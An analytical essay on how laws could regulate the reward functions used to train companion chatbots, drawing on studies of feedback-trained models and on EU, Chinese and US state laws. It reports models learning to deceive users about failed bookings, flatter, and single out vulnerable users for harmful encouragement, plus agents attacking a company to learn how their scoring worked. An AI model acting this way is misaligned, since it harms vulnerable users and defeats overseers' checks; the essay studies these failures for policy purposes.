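*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what can happen when a chatbot is rewarded for satisfying users, a reward few legislators would object to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then retrained the model to make well-received replies more likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four kinds of setting.

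| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The appearance of success, since users could not see the booking tool fail | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after the user had tried it | To leave out the risks |
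| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all cases. They carried over to related topics and often to other kinds of settings. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

Because it is unrealistic for every user to approve of harmful encouragement, Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with a mix of simulated users. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but a small minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sound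 advice. The effect did not depend on telling the model outright that these users were gullible.

If a chatbot gives sound advice to 100 such users, 98 approve. If it encourages all 100, only 2 approve. If it gives the 98 sound advice and encourages the other 2, all 100 approve, so a chatbot that treats vulnerable people worse scores highest. The targeting also makes the harm hard to find. About two-thirds of random samples of twenty conversations would include no one from the vulnerable 2 per cent. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with the 2 per cent minority scored no worse than the original.

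Two common remedies did less than Williams and colleagues expected. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 per cent of the data, which improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped claiming false bookings but turned to a subtler deception, discouraging users from booking at all, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

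The model's written reasoning was not much use either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, so a court should be slow to treat it as evidence of intent or innocence.

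The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback does not represent users in general and that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority who give this kind of feedback would be enough. They could not train on longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, because the training became unstable, so the study does not show whether slower forms of influence would appear.

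### The update that users liked

Evidence from real users comes from a commercial product and is much less controlled. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, reached all users by 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

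Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately. The finished model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so they had no measurement to set against the good results. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, even though its published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

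OpenAI judged the trial with users partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on that test. Evidence of this kind from a company shows a regulator that training raised the score, but it shows very little about whether the score still measures anything worthwhile.

OpenAI first blamed the flattery in its GPT-4o update on too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as a decision to put heavier weights on user satisfaction. OpenAI was less definite in its later account, where it blamed a combination of changes and mentioned that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. A rule capping one weight would have prevented the problem if that weight alone was too high, but if the combination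 was at fault, the update might still have flattered people with every part under its cap.

### Incentives without a term

Neither the thumbs-up reward nor the update needed a term for dependence, anger or false bookings, because the harmful behaviour raised the score for something else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general account of how this happens, using a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing influences another. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the arrows lead from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Removing the variable from the reward formula does not remove the incentive if the variable still influences something the formula scores.

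Suppose a companion chatbot is rewarded only for its user's ratings, added up over two evenings. Reply A gets an 8 tonight, and tomorrow the user, rested and independent, gives a 7, for a total of 15. Reply B gets a 6 tonight but leaves the user a little more dependent on the chatbot, and tomorrow she gives it a 10. The total is 16, so training favours B, even though b is zero and the formula includes neither minutes nor dependence.

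Farquhar and colleagues propose scoring each action during training as if the sensitive variable had developed as it would under some default action. If reply A is the default, reply B gets its own 6 for tonight plus the 7 that an independent user would have given tomorrow. Its total of 13 is below A's 15, and the system no longer has an incentive to make her dependent.

The calculation relies on an estimate of what the user would have done after a reply she never received. Experiments generally cannot supply that estimate beyond a single step, so the company has to rely on a model of its users. The method also removes only the incentive, so the chatbot could still make people dependent as a side effect. The proposal is therefore safe only where unintended influence seldom does much damage, which may not be true for lonely people.

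Farquhar and colleagues list the machinery that computes the score as one of their sensitive variables. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Because the score was part of a test, the finding does not show which training reward produced the behaviour. It does suggest that a law on reward functions should not assume that the system will leave the scoring alone.

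### What a rule on the reward can reach

A ban on one reward term is too narrow if the company can get the same result by rewarding something else. If a statute forbade rewards for minutes of use, the company could train on thumbs-up or return visits, and OpenAI's update would have been lawful. In finance, Farquhar and colleagues note that the law might forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price, since deliberate influence on prices may be market manipulation. But a program rewarded only for profit would still gain by moving the price if its trades were large enough. The ban would also need a rule about conduct, such as the existing prohibition on manipulation.

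A wider ban would also prohibit harmless or useful rewards. A rule against any use of minutes in the reward would outlaw the term whose points the chatbot gives back at the end, which does no harm and may shorten training. It would also outlaw a term that subtracted points for keeping someone up after midnight. A rule against all user feedback would have stopped the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's update, but it would also have removed a useful warning, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A ban on any reward that a system could win by manipulation would leave very little. Williams and colleagues argue that every form of feedback is imperfect and open to gaming, whether it comes from users, paid raters or other AI models.

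A rule on the reward is most useful when a term directly rewards behavior the legislature wants to reduce and nothing offsets that reward. The term for minutes in the original R does this, and setting b to zero makes unfinished stories much rarer. The training data must still contain cases where the good reply and the long reply differ. Otherwise, the chatbot could learn from ratings alone to prolong conversations.

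Such a rule also helps where tests of behaviour are weak. In the experiment with the 2 per cent minority, the benchmarks missed the harm, but anyone who knew that users' own thumbs-up ratings were the reward could have foreseen the risk. A rule could require companies to use ratings from paid annotators instead. Annotators have weaknesses too, but as Williams and colleagues observe, the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Companies would be less able to adapt a chatbot to each user, which is part of what people want from a companion.

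A milder rule could let the company use the signal but require further testing when the company introduces it. OpenAI knew when it added thumbs-up data to the reward, so it would have known when the rule applied. A duty to test for flattery at that point, using a measure that did not depend on users' approval, would have given the expert testers' doubts some weight before the launch.

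## How to word a standard for an objective

Legislators who want to stop companies from training chatbots to keep people up at night need wording that a company can follow and a court can apply. They first have to decide how much to specify in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines the forbidden conduct beforehand, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it later.

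### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between the two largely as a question of cost, because somebody has to work out what good conduct is. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because each company has to interpret them before it acts and a court has to interpret them again afterwards.

Suppose a regulator would have to spend $5 million on research to write a rule with a sensible limit for b, the weight on minutes in a companion chatbot's reward. Under a standard that only requires a reasonable weight, each company would instead spend $200,000 on lawyers and experts to guess which weight a court would call reasonable. The standard would cost $2 million in total for 10 companies and $20 million for 100, so it is cheaper than the rule only if there are fewer than 25 companies.

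Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. He also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule against any reward for minutes is simple, but it catches some harmless cases. Legislators could add exceptions, such as one for a term that subtracts points after midnight, and still settle everything in advance.

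Training blurs the distinction between rules and standards, because a company told to be reasonable still has to decide how to score reasonableness. Nay (2023) argues in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that AI reverses the usual division of effort. Teaching a model a standard takes a lot of work, but the model can then easily apply it to situations nobody listed. This saves effort only if the model applies the standard roughly as a court would.

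Rules can also be less precise than they look. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations. Companies would probably also measure "minutes of use" differently. One might stop counting when the user puts the phone down, and another when the app closes.

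A clause can apply to the designer's purpose, the terms of the reward function, the ranking of those terms, or the effects on people. The choice determines what a regulator has to prove.

| Target | Sample clause | What the regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No company may train a chatbot in order to prolong conversations. | What the people in charge wanted |
| Terms | No company may compute a reward from time of use. | Which data went into the score |
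| Ranking | No company may let time of use outweigh safety. | How much safety the training would give up for more minutes |
| Effects | No company may offer a chatbot that makes people lose sleep. | What users did, and what they would have done otherwise |

### From purpose to effect in the EU AI Act

A clause about purpose is easy to enforce against a company that writes its purpose down, as Meta's researchers did when they published their goal of raising engagement. Other companies would soon learn to state a different purpose. Purposes are also mixed. A team may lengthen conversations because it believes lonely people benefit. And the clause misses behavior that nobody intended. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot rewarded only for a thumbs-up learned to single out vulnerable users.

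The European Commission's original proposal for Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The final text covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that legislators also added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to effects on groups. But they narrowed the ban by requiring that the distortion "appreciably" impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that the harm be significant.

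The final text also uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative" techniques, so a company could still argue that manipulation was nobody's purpose. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) rejects most of that defence. It defines a technique as purposefully manipulative if its designers meant it to undermine free choice or if it "objectively" aims to do so. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Commission's examples include a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one that learns to deceive because deception makes it better at its task.

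The Commission makes an exception if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and limit significant harm. A court could decide whether manipulation was incidental by asking whether the training rewarded it. A chatbot that invents a train time is usually not rewarded for influencing the user. But if it encourages a dependent user to do something harmful and gets a thumbs-up for it, training has reinforced the manipulation. On this reading, the chatbot that singled out 2 per cent of its users would fall outside the exception. On a looser reading, its maker could point to the sound advice that everyone else received and to the safety examples mixed into the training, however little they helped.

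The guidelines are also non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. A court could still decide that "purposefully" requires a person with a purpose.

A regulator who relies on effects must prove a chain of causes rather than anyone's intent. Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must plausibly have caused the distorted decision, and that decision must have caused significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The company could measure how much longer reply B, the unfinished story, keeps people talking than reply A by giving users one or the other at random. This would not show that an unfinished story appreciably impairs anyone's ability to decide, and one night of too little sleep is hardly a significant harm. A year of such nights might be for a fourteen-year-old, because the Commission considers cumulative effects, duration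 and the vulnerability of the people affected.

The Commission wants the ban read narrowly, since violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. An ordinary reward for minutes of use would therefore probably not breach Article 5(1)(a) unless the regulator could connect it to serious harm.

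The Commission suggests drawing on EU consumer law, which has an easier standard of proof. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. But the average consumer is a poor benchmark for a system that adapts to each person and may treat only a few vulnerable people badly.

### Choosing the terms

A clause about the terms of the reward requires no proof of intent or harm, but its effect depends heavily on the verb. If it forbids rewards "computed from" time of use, an inspector can check which data the scoring program reads, but the company can switch to rewarding return visits, which may serve it just as well. If the clause forbids rewards "correlated with" time of use, it prevents that switch but may also prohibit honest quality ratings, since a good bedtime story also takes longer to tell.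 American rules on mortgage loan officers' pay contain a more careful test for such stand-ins.

A statute could instead require the reward function to include a particular term, such as one for safety, but somebody would have to translate "safety" into a formula. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers encode safe driving as always giving way, so the car never makes its turn at a busy junction. The paper lists several problems that need more research, including how to measure how well a technical objective matches a policy goal. A regulator could therefore ask a company to explain its translation, but could not yet check it against an agreed measure.

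### Ranking safety above engagement

In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064, that tried to regulate the ranking. The bill, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six things. Five were kinds of harmful conduct:

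- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes above accuracy or safety

The sixth was "optimizing engagement in a manner that supersedes" the guardrails against the other five. The state could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and children who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages.

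Optimising for engagement would have remained lawful in itself. Reply B is not on the list of harmful conduct, so a company could have left b at 0.2 and kept training its chatbot to tell unfinished stories. The sixth clause was much narrower than the bill's stated target. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said that it targeted "addictive engagement", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

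The sixth clause, on engagement, may even have been redundant. A chatbot that can foreseeably encourage self-harm to keep a child talking already fails the first clause, and if a chatbot can do none of the five things the other clauses prohibit, engagement has not superseded any guardrail. The sixth clause would add something only if it applied to the chatbot's design. A company would then break it by training on a formula in which enough minutes of use could outweigh a guardrail, even if the finished chatbot passed every test of its conduct. It is unclear from the wording whether the clause was meant this way.

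The design reading is easiest to test on a weighted sum, in which the company adds up the terms after multiplying each by a weight:

R = rating + 0.2 × minutes − 50 × violations.

With a penalty of 50 points and a weight of 0.2 points per minute, any violation that brings more than 250 extra minutes of use raises the score. For a child who talks to the chatbot for half an hour a day, that is just over eight days of use. Suppose the chatbot persuades her not to confide in her mother, and she keeps using it for another month as a result. If the training credits the reply with all that later use, the reply gains 180 points for 900 minutes and loses only 50. If the company's checks catch only one violation in five, the average penalty falls to 10 points, and 50 extra minutes are enough to offset it.

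Specialists can set such exchange rates badly too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientist W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, applied eight checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. People prefer the parked car, but a reward for distance can favour the one that crashes. Another check works out how often a car could crash before its reward function would rank driving below staying parked. If a car earned 1 point per kilometre and lost 100 for a crash, driving would be worthwhile as long as it crashed less than once every 100 kilometres. A human driver who crashed that often would soon lose her licence. The reward functions came from research papers, so the findings do not describe the cars now on the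 road, but they suggest that a regulator should not assume a penalty is large enough just because an expert chose it.

A company can avoid the exchange rate by using a constraint. It trains the chatbot to raise the rating and the minutes as far as possible while keeping the violation rate at or below a fixed limit. The table compares three possible versions of a chatbot, all with an average rating of 7.

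| Version | Minutes per conversation | Violations per 1,000 conversations | Score with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 0 | 11 |
| Middling | 25 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Clingy | 40 | 50 | 12.5 |

With the penalty, the clingy version wins. A limit of 10 violations per 1,000 conversations rules out the clingy version, however long its conversations are, so the middling one wins. A limit of 5 leaves only the cautious version.

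A penalty above 100 would also have selected the cautious version here. But if the company found a version that kept children talking for two hours, with 50 violations per 1,000 conversations, the penalty would have to exceed 400 to have the same effect. A legislature that set a penalty instead of a constraint would have to foresee how good chatbots might become at keeping people talking.

A constraint can be hard to recognise in the code. Training programs often enforce one through a penalty that rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it. An inspector who found a penalty of 50 would need to know whether it was fixed or the program kept adjusting it to meet a limit.

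Someone also has to choose the limit on how often the harmful behavior may occur. For encouraging self-harm, zero seems the natural choice, and AB 1064's phrase "not foreseeably capable" comes close to requiring it. But a company can hardly guarantee zero from a chatbot that can write almost anything, except by barring children from using it. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the bill in October 2025, writing that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025).

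Any limit above zero means openly accepting some violations. With a limit of one violation per 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day could have ten a day and still comply. Few legislators would want to vote for that number, though they could leave it to an agency. The company would also have no reason to do better than the limit, and if violations brought extra minutes of use, training would tend to use up the whole allowance. Keeping a penalty alongside the limit would give the company some reason to go lower.

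According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064 Third Reading* (2025), amendments of 5 September 2025 had already removed the bill's more direct provision on training, which restricted the use of children's personal information. Industry groups had objected that nobody could review each piece of training data individually, and they remained opposed after the amendments.

Critics' main remaining complaint was vagueness. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that whether a reply encourages disordered eating or puts a child's beliefs above the facts is "highly subjective and context dependent". Weight-loss tips may help one child and harm another who has an eating disorder, and the chatbot would not have that information unless the child mentioned it. A limit on the rate of violations does not solve this, because two inspectors who disagree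 about what counts as a violation will measure different rates for the same chatbot.

### A duty to act in the user's interest

A legislature could require companies to train chatbots to act in the user's interest, without specifying terms and limits. Newsom's message shows the appeal of such wording. He rejected a list of six prohibitions as too broad, but promised to work on a bill that would let young people use AI in "the best interests of children", a more open standard than any item on the list.

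The law already imposes duties of this kind, called fiduciary duties, on people with power over someone else's affairs, such as doctors, lawyers, trustees and investment advisers. Nay proposes imposing them on AI systems too. He imagines an AI adviser whose client asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. It takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a huge fortune raises the average. The designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she reaches a comfortable minimum instead. It buys investments whose stated value meets the minimum, but which she cannot sell without collapsing their price. Each correction leaves another gap, whereas an instruction to act as a fiduciary would cover gaps that nobody had listed. A model could learn what that instruction means from court evaluations of hundreds of thousands of actions by alleged fiduciaries.

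Nay also tested whether language models recognise the duty, using thousands of labels drawn from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 was right 78 per cent of the time and its predecessor 73 per cent. A model from 2020 managed 27 per cent, worse than guessing. The trend supports Nay's expectation that more capable models will understand legal standards better. However, a model that recognises disloyalty in a court opinion may still be disloyal if its training rewards disloyalty, as GPT-4o flattered users despite OpenAI's guidelines.

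A duty to the client also does little to protect strangers. In another of Nay's examples, the adviser causes a plane crash after betting against the companies that will suffer from it. The client gains, so the adviser's loyalty to her doesn't protect the passengers. Nay argues that legal standards in general aim to reduce harm to others, but here the passengers' protection would have to come from laws other than the duty to the client.

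The stronger objection is that "the user's interest" is vague. The user who cannot sleep wants to hear the end of the story, but she also wants to be rested in the morning. An investment client's interests are mostly financial, so a court can compare her returns and fees with those of other clients, but such cases offer little guidance on how long a companion should keep talking at midnight. On Kaplow's analysis, each company would have to pay to predict how a court would apply the standard. Some companies might withdraw their products out of caution, and others might carry on until somebody sued.

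The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment advisers, defends its broad standard by arguing that advisers need flexibility to fit it to their services. Nay quotes this with approval. But for a companion chatbot, the same flexibility would let the company decide what loyalty means until a court disagreed. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by writing rules for situations that come up millions of times, such as a user saying goodnight, and keeping the broad standard for the rest.

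The duty is clearer about conflicts of interest. Fiduciaries generally may not let their own gain decide what they do for a client. If a company charges by the minute and rewards its chatbot for minutes of use, a court could identify the conflict without deciding how much companionship a lonely person needs. Applied this way, the duty would work much like a ban on including minutes in the reward function, but it would be harder to evade, because a company that switched to rewarding return visits would still have a conflict if it earned money from them. The regulator would have to show how the company earned its revenue and how that revenue depended on what the chatbot was rewarded for, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own records.

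## Laws that forbid an objective

Since 2022, China and several American states have passed laws against addictive software. These laws forbid certain aims, replies or product features, but none mentions a weight on minutes or any other term of a reward function. A company that trains a companion chatbot with b at 0.2 would be treated very differently under each law.

### China's ban on designing for dependence

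China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, forbid providers from setting up models that induce addiction. Because the ban applies to the model, a provider cannot comply just by changing the interface. But the ban depends on the model's effect on people, so a company could presumably keep rewarding its model for the minutes users spend until a regulator showed that the model induced addiction.

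In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on AI companion services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures, which came into force on 15 July. They apply to providers that offer the public in China AI services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

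Two of the bans concern dependence, and both protect adults as well as children. Providers must not design a service to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also must not cater to users so excessively that users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. The first ban comes closer to forbidding an objective than any other law in this section, because it concerns the aim of the design.

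A b of 0.2 would show that the company wanted longer conversations. A regulator would still have to argue that this amounts to designing for addiction, and the company could answer that people naturally stay longer with a companion they like. Internal records might settle the dispute, for example by showing that the company chose b after seeing that it kept a few users talking all night. If the company had set b to zero and trained on thumbs-up ratings, it might have had no such aim, but the ban on excessive catering could still apply if the chatbot learned to flatter lonely users.

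Other articles are more concrete. A provider must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to delay them, which rules out pleading. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The article on training covers data, including its lawful origin, labelling and diversity, and leaves the choice of reward to the provider.

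### How the large platforms complied

The largest platforms complied by withdrawing user-built characters. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) reports that Tencent closed those in its app Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July, the companies behind Doubao and Qwen announced that they would do the same around the deadline. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. Users got ten days' notice, and some had spent years teaching a character to talk like a dead relative or partner. The general-purpose assistants in the same apps remained available.

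According to Just Security, the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" is unclear and the measures leave much of the judgement to providers. Removing the characters that existed purely for company was a quick way to avoid this uncertainty. A platform that lowered b instead would have had to persuade regulators that it had lowered it enough. The fines, at most about $30,000, are unlikely to have worried companies of this size, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

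This compliance was blunt because it removed harmless characters along with harmful ones, and because a company can close a feature without changing what it trains its models to do. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July stated only that the app "may" require age verification. When the app's minor mode was on, four characters remained: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. Smaller companion apps also kept running. A user who moved from Doubao to one of them could have ended up with a chatbot whose training gave more weight to minutes of use than Doubao's had.

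The line between tools and companions also leaves a gap, because a writing assistant can become a confidant even if nobody built it as one. The safety assessment that providers must file before launch covers training data and hours of use, but Just Security notes that it has no separate category for emotional dependence.

### Oregon and the purpose of a compliment

American states have mostly limited their rules on engagement to children. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies when an operator, the company that makes an AI companion available, knows or has grounds to suspect that a user is a minor. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the companion from using any system that gives the child compliments or other rewards "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" spent with it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

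These rewards are things the child receives, such as compliments, badges and day counters. She never receives the training score, so keeping b at 0.2 would not in itself break the law, but it could serve as evidence. Suppose a chatbot compliments a fourteen-year-old every time she comes back. If the company trained it on minutes of use, her lawyer could argue that the compliments are there to maximise her time, since the training selected for that. If the company trained it only on ratings, and compliments happened to rate well, her lawyer would not have that evidence. The same compliments might therefore be unlawful from one company and lawful from another.

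Reply B, the unfinished story, fits the clause badly because it withholds something the child wants. To apply the clause, a court would have to treat the eventual ending as part of a system of rewards. Yet the words "reinforcing behavior" are broad enough to cover praise for finished homework, unless the software is exempt as a program that operates solely for purposes such as education. A separate clause is much easier to apply. It requires reasonable measures against unsolicited messages of feigned distress, loneliness or abandonment when a child wants to end the conversation.

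California had considered a similar ban in 2025, in a bill that became the first state law on companion chatbots for minors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) analyses a July draft that barred chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging more use. The analysis traces flattery by chatbots to reinforcement learning that favours pleasant short-term interactions. It also quotes the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Although the committee had this research on training, the draft regulated what chatbots give their users.

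Neither ban survived. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) finds no limit on optimising for engagement in the enacted SB 243. Unlike the Californian draft, Oregon's clause covers rewards on any schedule and requires a purpose.

### Washington's list of techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It binds operators who know that a user is a minor or whose chatbot is directed to minors. They must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The act gives eight examples:

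- prompting the child to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic partnership
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
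- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship

The three examples that contain the words "designed to" are open to dispute over what the operator intended. For the other five, a record of the conversation should usually be enough to show whether the example applies.

Taken literally, the general phrase could even cover the reward function, because a reward term for minutes is a technique that causes a chatbot to prolong relationships. However, all eight examples are things a chatbot says or does, and courts often interpret a general phrase by the examples that follow it. The phrase is more likely to be used against kinds of reply that are not listed, since the word "including" leaves the list open. Reply B could count if a court found it manipulative and decided that the extra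 half-hour prolonged an emotional relationship, though an operator could argue that it prolonged a story instead.

### California's rules on replies, time and feeds

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that approach the subject differently. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text of the first, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the bill's duties begin on 1 July 2027.

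SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct towards a child, including discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, and giving praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". None of the fourteen is defined by its purpose. A prosecutor in California therefore need only compare the praise with what the child had done, whereas one in Washington may have to show that excessive praise was designed to create attachment.

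The bill's default settings also limit a child to one hour of companion chatbot use at a stretch and two hours a day, and turn push notifications off. Only a parent can change these settings. The time limit can change what training favours even if b stays at 0.2. Reply B normally leads to 30 minutes of use, but if only 15 minutes of the hour remain, it can lead to at most 15.

| Minutes left in the hour | Score of A | Score of B | Share of B after training |
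|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 10 | 12 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 10 | 9 | 38% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 27% |

These figures use the same assumptions as before about the starting point and the penalty for drift, and also assume that the chatbot can tell how much time is left. The limit works only near the end of the hour. In the first half-hour, the incentive to tell unfinished stories is as strong as ever, and a company could still train the chatbot to bring users back the next day.

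A clause on data may come closer to regulating the reward function than anything else in SB 1119. Operators may not use a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot beyond what is necessary for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child requested or protecting safety. A log of how long a particular child talked is probably personal information, and training a chatbot to keep the child talking longer is hard to describe as necessary to the requested service. On this reading, the company could not compute R from how long children talk. It could still compute R from how long adults talk and offer children the resulting chatbot, which would have learned the habits that kept adults talking.

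The second bill, AB 1709, would bar social media platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026). The definition begins like a ban on an objective, covering psychologically exploitative features "intended to maximize engagement" that foreseeably lead to compulsive use. But it then lists only addictive feeds, autoplay and whatever the state's attorney general adds by regulation. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that selects other users' posts based on information about the viewer.

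It is unclear whether the opening words are a further condition or only describe the listed features. If they are a condition, a platform could defend its feed by showing that it was trained for something other than engagement, such as what users say they value a week later. If they only describe the features, that feed is as unlawful as one trained to maximise time spent, and a platform has no legal reason to choose the better objective. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* quotes Newsom as saying at the signing, "This is about the features themselves," which favours the second reading.

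The bill began as a complete ban on young people's access to social media, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied for amendments. California Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026) describes an April draft in which addictive features "may include" notifications and endless scrolls as well as feeds and autoplay. The final list is shorter, which makes it easier to follow but also easier to design around. A companion chatbot seems to fall outside it, because it writes its own replies rather than selecting other users' posts.

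Addictive design was also among the subjects of the European Commission's 2025 public consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act.

The table applies the laws to a company whose companion chatbot has a fourteen-year-old user. Only the Chinese measures would give an adult user similar protection against dependence.

| Law | Training with b = 0.2 | Giving reply B | Pleading when she says good night |
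|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 measures | Possible breach, if it amounts to designing for addiction | Doubtful | Breach if it obstructs her exit |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Lawful, but evidence of purpose | Probably lawful | Covered |
| Washington HB 2225 | Probably lawful | Arguable | Covered |
| California SB 1119 | Lawful, with limits on using children's data | Lawful unless it discourages a break | Covered if it discourages a break |
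| California AB 1709 | Outside the law | Outside the law | Outside the law |

In the three states' chatbot laws, "covered" means the company must take reasonable measures to prevent the conduct. A single plea that occurred despite those measures would not necessarily be a breach.

### Whether companies can follow such terms

Critics usually object that nobody can tell in advance what these laws forbid. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, complained in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that the bill did not define "suggestive dialogue" or "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". It predicted lawsuits about tone, context and intent, and expected companies to block harmless conversations as a precaution. Both phrases stayed in the act. Gluck adds that the example about discouraging breaks could cover a wide range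 of engagement patterns.

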